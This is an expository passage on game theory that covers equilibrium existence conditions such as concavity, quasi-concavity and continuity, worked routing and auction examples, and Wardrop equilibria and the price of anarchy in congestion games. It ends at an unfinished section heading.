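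### Payoffs that are not concave

When a player chooses a single number, a smooth payoff is concave if its second derivative in that number is never positive. When a player chooses several numbers, checking concavity in each one separately is not enough. Suppose one player picks both p and q between 0 and 1 and receives pq. The payoff is linear in p and linear in q, but it is not concave in the pair, because it equals 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1) and only 1/4 at the midpoint, which is less than the average of 1/2. The payoff must be concave along every straight line through the player's own strategy set. For a smooth payoff, this means that the matrix of second derivatives in the player's own variables has no positive eigenvalue anywhere. Often no calculation is needed, because sums of convex costs are convex, and so is the larger of two convex costs.

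The standard example of a failed condition is a pursuit game in which players 1 and 2 pick x and y between 0 and 1. Player 1 tries to maximise (x − y)² and player 2 tries to minimise it. The strategy sets are compact and convex, and the payoffs are continuous because they are polynomials. Player 2's payoff, −(x − y)², is concave in y, but player 1's payoff is convex in x instead of concave.

Player 2's best response is y = x. Player 1's best response is the end of the interval farther from y, which is at least 1/2 away from y. These conditions can't both hold, so there is no pure equilibrium. If y starts at 0.2, player 1 moves to 1, player 2 follows to 1, player 1 moves to 0, player 2 follows to 0, and the cycle repeats.

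The game has a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 picks 0 or 1 with probability one half each and player 2 picks y = 1/2. Player 2's expected cost is (y² + (1 − y)²)/2, which is lowest at y = 1/2. Against y = 1/2, player 1 receives 1/4 from choosing 0 or 1 and less from any choice in between. Only player 1, whose payoff fails the concavity condition, has to randomise.

### Concave costs on two links

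The same thing happens in routing when a latency falls as the load grows. Suppose two players each send 1 unit of traffic from one place to another over links A and B. Player 1 uses a scheduled carrier that runs more often on a busier link, and has latency 3 − load. Player 2 drives its own trucks, suffers from congestion, and has latency 1 + load. Let x and y be the amounts that players 1 and 2 send over A. The load is x + y on A and 2 − x − y on B, so player 1's cost is

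C₁ = x(3 − x − y) + (1 − x)(1 + x + y) = 1 + 3x + y − 2x² − 2xy.

The coefficient of x² is −2, so the cost is concave in x and is lowest at x = 0 or x = 1. The cost is 1 + y if player 1 sends everything over B and 2 − y if player 1 sends everything over A. Player 1 therefore sends everything over the link that player 2 uses more, which is A when y is above 1/2 and B when y is below 1/2.

Player 2's cost is

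C₂ = y(1 + x + y) + (1 − y)(3 − x − y) = 3 − x − 3y + 2xy + 2y²,

which is convex in y and lowest at y = (3 − 2x)/4. If player 1 is on A, player 2 puts only 1/4 there. Player 1 then prefers B, so player 2 puts 3/4 on A, and player 1 goes back to A. There is no pure equilibrium.

In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 tosses a fair coin to send everything over A or everything over B, and player 2 sends half over each. Player 2's cost is linear in x, so its expected value depends only on the average of x, which is 1/2. Player 2's best response is therefore y = (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2. When y = 1/2, player 1's cost is 1.5 whether it sends everything over A or over B.

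This game also shows how the marginal-cost shortcut can mislead. At x = y = 1/2, each link has load 1, and the marginal cost on both links is 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 for player 1 and 2 + 1/2 = 2.5 for player 2. Solving for equal marginal costs, as we did for the haulage firms, would give this profile, but it is not an equilibrium. Player 1's cost there is 2, and sending everything over one link would reduce it to 1.5. When a player's cost is concave, the split that equalizes marginal costs is the player's worst.

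### Quasi-concave payoffs

When strategy sets are separate, quasi-concavity can replace concavity, as the proof showed. For a player who chooses one number, a quasi-concave payoff only rises, only falls, or rises and then falls, with flat stretches allowed. Blume, in *Nash Equilibrium*, states the existence theorem with quasi-concave payoffs.

In the two-producer example, a price below zero is unrealistic, so suppose the price is 12 − x − y or zero, whichever is larger. If y = 4, producer 1's profit is x(8 − x) up to x = 8, and 0 beyond that. The profit is 12 at x = 6 and 0 at x = 10, an average of 6, but it is 0 at the midpoint, x = 8, so it is not concave. It rises, falls and then stays flat, so it is still quasi-concave, and an equilibrium exists.

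Increasing transformations of a payoff also preserve quasi-concavity. Pure equilibria depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so we can replace a positive payoff with its logarithm before testing it. For example, the payoff pq is not concave, but for positive p and q its logarithm, log p + log q, is concave, so pq is quasi-concave. This does not work for mixed equilibria, because taking logarithms changes how a player compares gambles.

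A sum of functions that meet the weaker condition may not meet it, which is why Rosen's sum needs concave payoffs. The same problem arises when a player's cost is a sum over links. Suppose a player divides 1 unit between two links with the square-root cost used earlier for bulk discounts, sending x on the first. The first link's cost, √x, only rises with x, and the second's, √(1 − x), only falls, so both are quasi-convex. Their sum is 1 at x = 0 and x = 1 but about 1.41 at x = 1/2, and a quasi-convex cost could not exceed 1 anywhere in between.

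This matters in routing, where a player's total cost is a sum over links. Almost any link cost that rises with the player's own traffic is quasi-convex, so testing each link separately doesn't show that the total cost is quasi-convex. Player 1 in the two-link game passes such a test, since the cost on each link rises with the amount player 1 sends there, yet the game has no pure equilibrium. The same problem arises when demand or prices are uncertain, because an expected payoff is a weighted sum. Convexity can be checked link by link, because a sum of convex functions is convex.

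Some games have pure equilibria even though their payoffs are not quasi-concave. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) describes a condition, due to Nishimura and Friedman (1981), that guarantees a pure equilibrium when payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are compact and convex. At every profile that is not an equilibrium, some player's best responses must all lie strictly on the same side of that player's current choice in at least one coordinate. The theorem covers some models in which firms compete on quantities or on the prices of differentiated products. The pursuit game fails the condition at x = y = 1/2, where player 1's best responses, 0 and 1, lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and player 2 is already playing a best response. The two-link game fails it at the same point for the same reason.

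### Mixed equilibria without concavity

Glicksberg's 1952 theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium when strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, even if the payoffs are not concave or the strategy sets are not convex. As in Nash's theorem, randomising removes the need for both conditions, because mixed strategies form a convex set and each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities.

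Mixed strategies over a continuous range form an infinite-dimensional set, so Glicksberg approximated it with finite-dimensional pieces, found a fixed point in each with Kakutani's theorem, and took a limit. The limit exists because the original strategy set is compact, so any sequence of probability distributions on it has a subsequence along which the average of every continuous function converges. On an unbounded set this can fail, because the probability can move off towards infinity.

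Compact sets and continuous payoffs are much easier to verify than concavity, but they guarantee only a mixed equilibrium, which is a weaker result. In the two-link game, player 2 sends half its traffic over A without knowing how the coin will land. If it lands on A, player 2's cost is 2, but it would have been 1.875 if player 2 had sent only a quarter there. If the players can see each other's traffic and adjust during the day, they won't stay at this equilibrium.

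One may also doubt that a firm chooses at random. Blume lists other ways to interpret a mixed equilibrium. Each player may stand for a large population, and each probability is the share of its members who make that choice. The probabilities may instead describe what the other players believe that player will do. Or, following John Harsanyi, each player may have small private reasons for its choices, which therefore look random from outside. Which interpretation fits depends on the application. For example, the population one suits a carrier's many customers better than one large firm.

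*STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) notes that mixed strategies in continuous games may need infinitely many choices. When the payoffs are polynomials, at least one equilibrium has each player mixing over finitely many choices, as in the pursuit game. But in the only equilibrium of one two-player game, both players draw from the Cantor distribution, which spreads its probability over a set of total length zero without giving any single point a positive share.

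If the payoffs aren't continuous, a game may have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. In a 1957 example by Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe, two players pick numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and whatever one wins the other loses. Player 1 loses 1 if y is above x by less than 1/2, gets 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and wins 1 otherwise. Even by randomising, player 1 can't guarantee an average above 1/3, and player 2 can't hold player 1's average below 3/7. These two limits would have to be equal if the game had an equilibrium, so it has none.

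### Games with jumps that still have equilibria

Payoffs often jump at ties and thresholds in economic models, so economists have looked for conditions that allow some jumps. The best known is better-reply security, from Reny (1999), *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*. Suppose a sequence of profiles approaches a profile that is not an equilibrium, and the payoffs along the sequence converge. The game is better-reply secure if, in every such case, some player has a choice that pays strictly more than that player's limiting payoff, even if the other players shift slightly from the limit profile. A pure equilibrium exists if the game is better-reply secure, the strategy sets are compact and convex, and the payoffs are bounded and quasi-concave.

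Price competition shows how to check for better-reply security. Two sellers with no costs set prices between 0 and 1 for one buyer, who buys from the cheaper seller. If the prices tie, the sellers split the sale equally. A seller's income rises with its own price up to the rival's price, halves at the tie, and is zero above it, so it is quasi-concave but discontinuous. Suppose both prices are positive and equal, say 1/2. As prices approach 1/2, the sellers' combined income approaches 1/2, so at least one seller's limiting income is 1/4 or less. That seller could charge 0.45 and earn 0.45, even if the other changed its price slightly. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller can earn more by raising its price part of the way to the other's. The game is therefore better-reply secure, and in its equilibrium both prices are 0.

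The one-player game with payoff x for x below 1 and 0 at x = 1 has no equilibrium, so it must fail the condition. It does fail, because the payoff tends to 1 as x approaches 1 from below, and no choice gives a payoff above 1.

A jump at a single point can destroy the equilibrium. Reny's 2020 review describes a game that Sion published in 1958. Player 2 pays 1 to player 1 if player 1 chooses 0 and player 2's number is at most 1/2, or if player 1 chooses 1 and player 2's number is above 1/2. Otherwise player 1 receives nothing. Payoffs are quasi-concave, and each player has a best response to every choice by the other. But player 1 can always get 1 after seeing player 2's choice, and player 2 can always avoid paying after seeing player 1's choice, so there is no pure equilibrium. Sion's theorem for games of this type would guarantee one, but the game violates its conditions at a single point,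 where player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1/2.

For mixed equilibria, the starting point is *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1986). It replaces each strategy set with increasingly fine grids. Nash's theorem gives a mixed equilibrium on each grid, and the paper finds conditions under which any limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game. Roughly, a player must be able to replace a choice with a random one very close to it and lose almost nothing, the payoffs may jump only along a few lines such as ties, and the sum of all payoffs must not drop suddenly at a limit.

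The all-pay auction is a good test of these conditions. Two bidders compete for a prize worth 1 to each. The higher bid wins, a coin toss settles ties, and both pay what they bid. Economists use this game to model lobbying and research races, where the losers don't get their effort back. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out all its equilibria in *The all-pay auction with complete information*.

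Suppose two bidders compete for a prize worth 1. Each bids between 0 and 1, both pay their bids, the higher bid wins, and a tie is broken at random. This game has no pure equilibrium. If the bids tie below 1, either bidder gains by bidding slightly more. If they tie at 1, each expects to lose 1/2 and would do better to bid 0. If they differ, the winner could have bid less and still won. Rosen's theorem doesn't apply, because the payoff jumps at ties and isn't quasi-concave. For example, against a bid of 0.5, bidding 0.4 yields −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from bidding 0 and the 0.4 from bidding 0.6.

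The game satisfies a condition that Monteiro and Page published in 2007. A bid above 1 is always worse than a bid of 0, so we can restrict bids to the range from 0 to 1. If the bids are x and y, the two payoffs add up to 1 − x − y, which is continuous in the bids. Each bidder can also protect the payoff from any planned bid against small changes in the other's bid by bidding slightly more, or by bidding 0 if the planned bid is too close to 1 to raise. These two properties, together with compact bid sets and bounded payoffs, guarantee a mixed equilibrium.

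In that equilibrium, both bidders draw their bids uniformly from 0 to 1. A bid of x then wins with probability x, so its expected payoff is x·1 − x = 0, and no bid does better. Their two bids add up to 1 on average, the full value of the prize.

If the prize is worth 2 to one bidder and 1 to the other, the stronger bidder still draws a bid uniformly from 0 to 1, while the weaker one bids 0 half the time and otherwise draws uniformly from the same range. The stronger bidder's expected gain is 1 and the weaker one's is 0. Baye and colleagues showed that with three bidders who value the prize equally there are infinitely many equilibria, including one in which one bidder always bids 0 and the other two bid as they would without the third.

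Sometimes the best repair is to change the rule for ties. Suppose one of the two sellers has no costs and the other has a cost of 1/2 per sale. If they split the sale at equal prices, there is no pure equilibrium. At a shared price of 1/2, for example, the seller without costs wants to charge just below 1/2, but there is no highest price below 1/2. If the buyer instead always picks the seller without costs when prices tie, both sellers charging 1/2 is an equilibrium. Simon and Zame proved in 1990 that under mild conditions there is always a tie-breaking rule that gives a mixed equilibrium. The modeller then has to judge whether that rule is plausible.

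### When a check fails

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails one may or may not have an equilibrium. McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky (2009) point out that many famous games in economics, including price competition, shop location, and quantity competition with fixed costs, have pure equilibria even though their payoffs have jumps.

An equilibrium can also exist when costs are concave, as a small change to the two-link game shows. Let both players have latency 3 − load, so that both costs are concave. If both send everything over A, the load there is 2 and each has a cost of 1. If one player stays on A and the other sends a share x over A, the second player's cost is 2 + x − 2x², which is lowest at x = 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use A, and likewise for both to use B. The original game had no pure equilibrium because one player preferred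 to share a link and the other preferred not to.

If a model fails a check, we can still guess a profile and test it directly against the definition of an equilibrium. We have to compare each player's choice with every alternative, not just nearby ones, because without concavity a choice can be better than all nearby ones but worse than a distant one. To show that no pure equilibrium exists, we have to rule out every profile. In the original two-link game that took one step, because player 1 only ever chooses 0 or 1, and player 2's best response to either makes player 1 switch.

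## Proving that a routing game has an equilibrium

The two haulage firms shared an origin, a destination and two roads. On a larger network, each player may have its own origin and destination, and the players' routes may only partly overlap. Rosen's conditions still hold under mild assumptions about the latencies.

In a splittable routing game, finitely many players each send a fixed amount of traffic across a network and may divide it over the routes in any proportions. Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, used the game to model users who share a communication network and each try to minimise their own delay. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, applied it to freight companies that hire trucks, trains, ships and planes from other firms. They also suggested internet service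 providers that rent capacity, and route-guidance services that direct many cars at once. *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* adds large internet companies, noting in 2020 that Netflix and YouTube each accounted for about 15% of the world's downstream traffic. Unlike a single commuter, each of these players sends enough traffic to slow itself down.

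### Flows on a network

A network consists of nodes, such as junctions or routers, and one-way links between them. Each player has an origin, a destination and a demand d, the amount it must send. Its strategy is a flow, a list of the amounts it sends over each link. No amount may be negative, and the flow must satisfy conservation, meaning that the amount the player sends out of a node minus the amount it brings in equals d at the origin, −d at the destination, and 0 at every other node.

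Suppose a firm sends 6 units from a port to a city, either directly or through a depot. If it sends 2 units directly, the other 4 go to the depot and, by conservation, must also leave it. If two roads lead from the depot to the city, the firm can split those 4 units between them however it likes.

These rules are linear equations and "≥" inequalities, so the set of allowed flows is convex and contains its boundary. It is non-empty if a route connects the origin to the destination. But it may be unbounded, because if there are roads in both directions between the depot and a warehouse, a firm could send any number of extra units back and forth without violating conservation.

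To make the set of flows compact, we can forbid each player from sending more than its demand d over any link. The allowed flows then form a bounded polyhedron. A flow without loops never exceeds this cap, and if latencies are non-negative and never fall as the load rises, removing a loop never raises a player's cost. No player can therefore gain by exceeding the cap, so an equilibrium of the capped game is also an equilibrium of the original one.

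We can add other linear constraints as long as some flow still satisfies them all. In *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, for example, the links can represent hours of the day, and each player spreads its electricity use over them. A limit on how much a player's use may change from one hour to the next is linear, so the strategy set stays convex.

### When a player's cost is convex

A player's cost is its own traffic on each link times the link's latency at the total load, summed over all links. If the latencies are continuous, so is the cost. The remaining condition is that each player's cost is convex in its own flow.

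Take one link, and suppose the other players send a total of s over it. If our player sends x, the load is z = x + s and the player's cost on the link is x·ℓ(x + s), where ℓ is the latency. The first derivative with respect to x is the marginal cost, ℓ(z) + x·ℓ′(z). Differentiating again gives

2ℓ′(z) + x·ℓ″(z).

The cost is convex in x if this is never negative. It depends on how much of the load belongs to the player, but there is a test that uses only the latency:

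ℓ never falls as the load rises, and 2ℓ′(z) + z·ℓ″(z) ≥ 0 at every load z.

Many papers write the inequality as 2c′(x) + x·c″(x) ≥ 0, where c is the latency and x is the load. The left side is the second derivative of x·c(x), so the test requires load × latency to be convex.

*Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) gives a short proof that this is enough. If ℓ″(z) ≥ 0, then 2ℓ′(z) + x·ℓ″(z) is a sum of non-negative terms. If ℓ″(z) < 0, then x·ℓ″(z) is at least z·ℓ″(z), because a player's own traffic x can't exceed the load z. The sum is therefore at least 2ℓ′(z) + z·ℓ″(z), which is non-negative by assumption.

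The table applies the test to some common latencies.

| Latency ℓ(z) | 2ℓ′(z) + z·ℓ″(z) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| αz + β, with α ≥ 0 | 2α | Passes |
| zᵖ, with p > 0 | p(p + 1)zᵖ⁻¹ | Passes |
| 1/(C − z), for z below C | 2C/(C − z)³ | Passes below C |
| log(1 + z) | (2 + z)/(1 + z)² | Passes |
| 1 − e⁻ᶻ | (2 − z)e⁻ᶻ | Passes only for loads up to 2 |
| 3 − z | −2 | Fails |
| 1/z | 0 | Fails, because the latency falls |

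Load × latency is convex for every convex increasing latency, because neither ℓ′ nor ℓ″ is negative. These latencies include the polynomials of degree 4 that the US Bureau of Public Roads introduced for road traffic, which Cominetti and colleagues cite as a standard choice. The product is also convex for some latencies that aren't convex themselves, such as √z, for which it is z^1.5.

The test also requires that latency not fall as load grows, because convexity of load × latency is not enough by itself. For example, the latency 1/z describes a link with a fixed total charge of 1 that users split in proportion to their traffic. Load × latency is always 1, and a constant is convex. But a player who sends x alongside s units from others pays x/(x + s), which is concave in x. The two-link game without a pure equilibrium in "Checking each condition, and what happens when one fails" uses the latency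 3 − z, which fails both parts of the test.

A latency that fails the test may still give convex costs if each player's traffic is small enough. For the latency 1 − e⁻ᶻ, where z is the total load on the link, the second derivative of a player's cost in their own traffic x is (2 − x)e⁻ᶻ, which is non-negative for any total load when x is at most 2. The theorem therefore applies if every player's demand is at most 2. The general test is stricter because it must cover the case where one player accounts for the whole load.

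If every link passes the test, a player's total cost is convex in the player's whole flow. The latencies may differ between players, for example when a heavy load slows trucks more than cars, because the theorem only requires each player's cost to be convex.

If the load on one link affects the latency of another, we have to test a player's total latency, because testing each link separately does not work. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, mention cross streets and two-way roads as examples. Suppose two links have loads z₁ and z₂ and latencies z₁ + 3z₂ and z₂ + 3z₁. If a player splits 1 unit between them, with x on the first link and no other traffic, the player's total latency is x² + (1 − x)² + 6x(1 − x) = 1 + 4x(1 − x). This is concave in x, although each link's latency increases linearly with the loads.

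### Existence, and demands that aren't fixed

Suppose that every player has at least one route, and that every latency is continuous, non-negative and passes the test. Each player's strategy set is then non-empty, convex and compact, and each player's cost is continuous in the profile and convex in that player's own flow. Rosen's theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium. Orda et al. and Cominetti et al. both use the theorem for this step. Whether the equilibrium is unique is a harder question, which is covered in "Testing whether the equilibrium is unique".

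The same argument covers players who choose how much to send. Shimkin's *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* describes two equivalent ways to model this. One subtracts from the player's cost a utility that depends on the amount sent. The other fixes the demand at its maximum and gives the player a private link for the traffic it decides not to send, with a cost equal to the lost utility. The utility must be concave, so that subtracting it keeps the cost convex. Shimkin's survey has "convex" here, which appears to be a slip. The amount sent also needs an upper limit, so that the strategy set is bounded.

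### Links with a capacity

In communication networks, a common choice of latency is 1/(C − z), where C is the link's capacity and z is its load. This is the average delay in a simple queue that serves C packets per second on average and receives z packets per second at random times. The latency grows without limit as the load approaches C, and is defined as infinite for loads of C or more. Rosen's theorem doesn't apply directly, because it requires finite costs and the players can together send enough traffic to overload a link.

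Orda and colleagues let costs be infinite, as long as they rise to infinity continuously, and apply Kakutani's theorem to the best-response map. The continuity condition excludes a hard limit at which the latency jumps from a finite value to infinity. Such a limit is better treated as a constraint that the players share, as in "Sharing a limited resource".

However, the resulting equilibrium may be one in which every player's cost is infinite and no player can make its own cost finite by rerouting alone. Suppose three one-way bridges U, V and W each have capacity 1.5 and latency 1/(1.5 − z) at load z, and two firms each send 1 unit. Firm 1 can cross U alone, or V and then W. Firm 2 can cross V alone, or U and then W. If both firms send everything by their two-bridge routes, W has a load of 2 and both costs are infinite. To bring W's load below 1.5, firm 1 would have to move more than half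 a unit to U, but firm 2 already has 1 unit there, so U can take less than half a unit more. Firm 2 faces the same problem with V, so this is an equilibrium. The game also has an equilibrium with finite costs, in which each firm sends about 0.31 units by its two-bridge route and the rest over its single bridge.

To exclude gridlock, Orda and colleagues assume that whenever some costs are infinite, at least one player with an infinite cost can make it finite by changing only its own flow. They label this assumption G5. The bridges violate this assumption. On parallel links with capacities, it means that total capacity exceeds total demand. The other players then always leave more free capacity than a player needs, so a player with an infinite cost can always reroute its flow to make the cost finite.

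A small gap remains for the latency 1/(C − z). Orda and colleagues assume that each link cost is continuous, but x/(C − z) isn't continuous at the point where the other players exactly fill the link and our player sends nothing. If the others send C − 2t and our player sends t, the player's cost is t/t = 1, however small t is. If our player sends t² instead, the cost tends to 0 as t shrinks.

On parallel links, we can avoid infinite latencies by changing the latency curve near capacity. Suppose two links have capacities 4 and 3, and two players send 2.5 units each. On each link, above a load of C − 0.1, where C is the link's capacity, we replace the latency curve with its tangent at that load. The new latencies are finite, convex and increasing, so Rosen's theorem gives an equilibrium of the modified game. We still have to show that this is also an equilibrium of the original game.

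The total spare capacity is 7 − 5 = 2, so at least one link has spare capacity of 1 or more. On that link the latency and its slope are both at most 1, so a player's marginal cost is at most 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. In equilibrium no player uses a link if its marginal cost is lower on another, so every link in use has a latency of at most 3.5. The latency is at least 10 wherever we changed it, so the equilibrium loads lie where the latencies are unchanged. The modified latencies are never higher than the original ones, so a deviation from equilibrium that doesn't lower a player's cost in the modified game doesn't lower it in the original game either.

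### Recognising an equilibrium

The marginal cost of a route is the sum of the player's marginal costs on its links. In the haulage example, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every player uses only routes with the lowest marginal cost. The same rule holds for any latencies that make each player's cost convex in their own flow, because a convex cost that no small change can lower is already at its minimum.

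A big network may have too many routes to list, so Orda and colleagues state the equilibrium condition in terms of links. For each player, let π(v) be the least marginal cost of getting from the player's origin to node v. In equilibrium, the player's marginal cost on a link from v to w is at least π(w) − π(v), with equality if the player uses the link.

An example from Cominetti and colleagues shows how this works when players share only part of the network. Firm 1 sends 2 units and firm 2 sends 3 units. Each has a private road, with latency z for firm 1 and 2z for firm 2, and both can use a shared road with latency z. Let a and b be the amounts that firms 1 and 2 send on the shared road. Equating each firm's marginal costs on its two roads gives

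2(2 − a) = 2a + b for firm 1, and
4(3 − b) = a + 2b for firm 2.

The solution is a = 12/23 ≈ 0.52 and b = 44/23 ≈ 1.91. All the amounts are positive and the latencies pass the test, so this is an equilibrium.

### Two links and n equal players

Suppose link A has latency ℓ(z) = z, where z is its load, and link B has constant latency 2. Each of n players sends 2/n, for a total demand of 2. The expression 2ℓ′ + zℓ″ equals 2 for A and 0 for B. Neither value is negative, so both latencies pass the test and an equilibrium exists.

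If every player sends an amount a of traffic on A, the load there is na and each player's marginal cost on A is na + a. The marginal cost on B is 2. Setting the two marginal costs equal gives a = 2/(n + 1), which is less than 2/n, so each player has some traffic left for B.

With two players, each puts 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. The load on A is 4/3, so each player's cost is (2/3)(4/3) + (1/3)·2 = 14/9, and the total cost is 28/9 ≈ 3.11. If one player instead sends its whole unit over A, the load on A becomes 5/3 and that player's cost rises to 5/3. When one player sends 2/3 over A, the other's cost from sending x over A is (x − 2/3)² + 14/9, so neither player can lower its cost by changing its split.

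A planner who controlled all the traffic would choose the load L on A that minimises the total cost, L² + 2(2 − L) = 3 + (L − 1)². The minimum is 3, at L = 1. In equilibrium the load is 2n/(n + 1), so the total cost is 3 + ((n − 1)/(n + 1))².

| Players | Each player's traffic on A | Load and latency on A | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 3.111 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 3.444 |
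| 10 | 0.182 | 1.818 | 3.669 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.980 | 3.961 |
| No player has noticeable influence | – | 2 | 4 |

A single player accounts for all the congestion on A and so chooses the optimum. With more players, each ignores the delay it causes the others, and the load on A grows.

### Many small players

The last row of the table shows a Wardrop equilibrium, a concept the transport researcher John Wardrop described in 1952. It applies to infinitely many travellers, each too small to affect any latency. In this equilibrium, every route in use has the lowest latency available. Here all the traffic uses A, which has a latency of 2, the same as B, so no traveller can save time by switching.

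The equilibria approach this outcome because a player's marginal cost exceeds the latency only by the player's own traffic times the slope of the latency function. This extra term vanishes as each player's traffic shrinks, so comparing marginal costs becomes the same as comparing latencies. In the example, the equilibrium latencies of A and B differ by 2/(n + 1), which is one player's traffic on A times the slope of 1.

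Haurie and Marcotte proved a general version of this limit in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983, journal publication 1985). As equal players split into ever smaller ones while total demand stays fixed, the total flows of the Nash equilibria tend to those of a Wardrop equilibrium.

The variational inequality gives a short argument when the latencies have bounded slopes. Let xᵢ be player i's traffic on a link in a Nash equilibrium, and yᵢ its traffic there in any other allowed profile. Then

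Σ [ℓ(z) + xᵢℓ′(z)]·(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all players and links. The part that contains ℓ′ is at most the steepest slope, times the largest player's demand, times the total of all the yᵢ. It tends to 0 as the players shrink. What remains is

Σ ℓ(z)·(w − z) ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over links and w stands for the loads in any other allowed profile. The possible loads form a compact set, so some subsequence of the equilibrium loads converges, and the limit satisfies this last inequality because the latencies are continuous. The inequality means that if we freeze the latencies at their current values, no other way of sending the traffic has a lower total travel time. So all the traffic must already be on the fastest routes, which makes the limit a Wardrop equilibrium.

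*Routing Game on Parallel Networks* bounds how fast this happens on parallel links. If the smaller players have the same options in proportion to their size, the distance between the Nash and Wardrop loads is at most a constant times the square root of the largest player's share of the population. The result requires the slope of every latency to stay above some positive number, and the constant grows as that number shrinks. The latency of link B has slope 0, so the theorem doesn't cover our example, but the loads in it still converge, with a gap of 2/(n + 1).

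### Beckmann's proof

Wardrop equilibria also have a simpler existence proof that doesn't need a fixed-point theorem. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten published it in 1956, and Correa and Stier-Moses explain it. For each link, take the area under the latency curve from 0 to the link's load, and add up these areas:

B = Σ ∫₀ᶻ ℓ(t) dt.

B has a minimum because it is continuous and the set of possible loads is compact. The derivative of each area with respect to its load is the latency, so moving a little traffic from one route to another changes B at a rate equal to the second route's latency minus the first's. At a minimum, this rate can't be negative when the first route is in use, so every route in use has the least latency, and the loads form a Wardrop equilibrium.

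In the example, B = L²/2 + 2(2 − L), where L is the load on A. Its derivative is L − 2, so B decreases as L rises to 2, the Wardrop equilibrium.

The proof requires only that the latencies be continuous. If they are also nondecreasing, B is convex and its minimum is much easier to find. The latency 1 − e⁻ᶻ meets both conditions, even though it fails the test for splittable games at high loads.

This method works for only some splittable games. One case is n equal players with the same origin and destination. Cominetti and colleagues show that their equilibrium loads minimise the total cost plus (n − 1) times B. In the example this is

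L² + 2(2 − L) + (n − 1)·[L²/2 + 2(2 − L)],

and setting its derivative to zero gives (n + 1)L = 2n, the same load as before. With one player only the total cost is left, and with many players B dominates, so the equilibrium moves from the optimum towards the Wardrop outcome.

Another case is straight-line latencies αz + β that are the same for all players. The players can then have different demands and routes, and the function to minimise is the sum over links of (α/2)(z² + Σxᵢ²) + βz, whose derivative with respect to xᵢ is player i's marginal cost. Harks points out that in general no such function exists when latencies are quadratic, so the existence proof for splittable games relies on a fixed-point theorem.

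### How costly the equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy, the usual measure of how costly equilibria are for the players as a group, is the largest possible ratio of an equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that it is 4/3 for Wardrop equilibria with latencies αz + β, where α and β are non-negative. Our example attains this ratio, with a total cost of 4 at equilibrium and a lowest possible total cost of 3.

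Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof of this bound. Let z be the equilibrium loads and w the optimal ones. By the inequality for Wardrop equilibria, the equilibrium cost Σ z·ℓ(z) is at most Σ w·ℓ(z). This sum equals the optimal cost Σ w·ℓ(w) plus Σ w·(ℓ(z) − ℓ(w)). For a straight-line latency with slope α, each term of the last sum is αw(z − w), which is at most αz²/4 and therefore at most a quarter of z·ℓ(z). So the equilibrium cost is at most the optimal cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, and therefore at most 4/3 of the optimal cost.

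With large players, the outcome can be worse than the Wardrop equilibrium. This cannot happen if all players are equal and share an origin and a destination. Cominetti and colleagues prove that in this case the total delay at equilibrium never exceeds the Wardrop total and never falls as the number of players grows. For straight-line latencies and n players, the ratio of the equilibrium total to the optimum is at most 4n²/((n + 1)(3n − 1)), or 16/15 for two players. But in their example with two private roads and a shared one, the total delay is about 10.48 at equilibrium, compared with 10 at the Wardrop equilibrium, which is also the optimum. Each firm gives too little weight to the other's delay, and together they overload the shared road. Over all networks and demands, Cominetti and colleagues bound the ratio by 1.5 for straight-line latencies, 2.56 for quadratic ones and 7.83 for cubic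 ones, compared with Wardrop ratios of 1.33, 1.63 and 1.90. Their method gives no finite bound for degree 4, the degree of the standard road formula. Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, characterised the worst ratio by the class of latencies allowed. According to *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (2017), their bound is exact for a large class of latencies and also holds for mixed equilibria.

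## Routing when traffic cannot be split

In an unsplittable routing game, each player must send its whole demand along one route, as a commuter with one car does. Because each player's traffic is fixed, a player minimises its cost by choosing the route with the least total latency.

Rosen's theorem doesn't apply to pure choices in this game, because a finite set of two or more routes is not convex. Some games of this kind still have a pure equilibrium and others have none, so we need other arguments to determine whether a particular game has one.

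### Splitting and randomising

We could make the strategy sets convex by letting players split their traffic or randomise over routes. The two approaches have different costs, as the haulage firms' coin toss showed, and different equilibria.

Suppose three drivers each send 1 unit of traffic over link A, which has latency t at load t, or link B, which has latency 2t. If they could split their traffic, each would send 2/3 of a unit over A in equilibrium. The loads would be 2 on A and 1 on B, so both latencies would be 2 and each driver's cost would be 2.

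Suppose instead that each driver picks A with probability p. A driver who picks A expects 2p others there, so the expected latency is 1 + 2p. On B it is 2(1 + 2(1 − p)) = 6 − 4p. These are equal when p = 5/6, and each driver's expected latency is then 8/3 ≈ 2.67. This is higher than with splitting because the drivers sometimes crowd onto the same link by chance. They also use B less, because a driver who picks B adds a whole unit of load there, compared with a third of a unit for a player who splits.

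Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, pointed out that choosing routes at random is not equivalent to splitting traffic among them. The same paper proves that when all players have the same amount of traffic, there is an equilibrium in which each player sends all of it along one route, without randomising.

### Players of equal size

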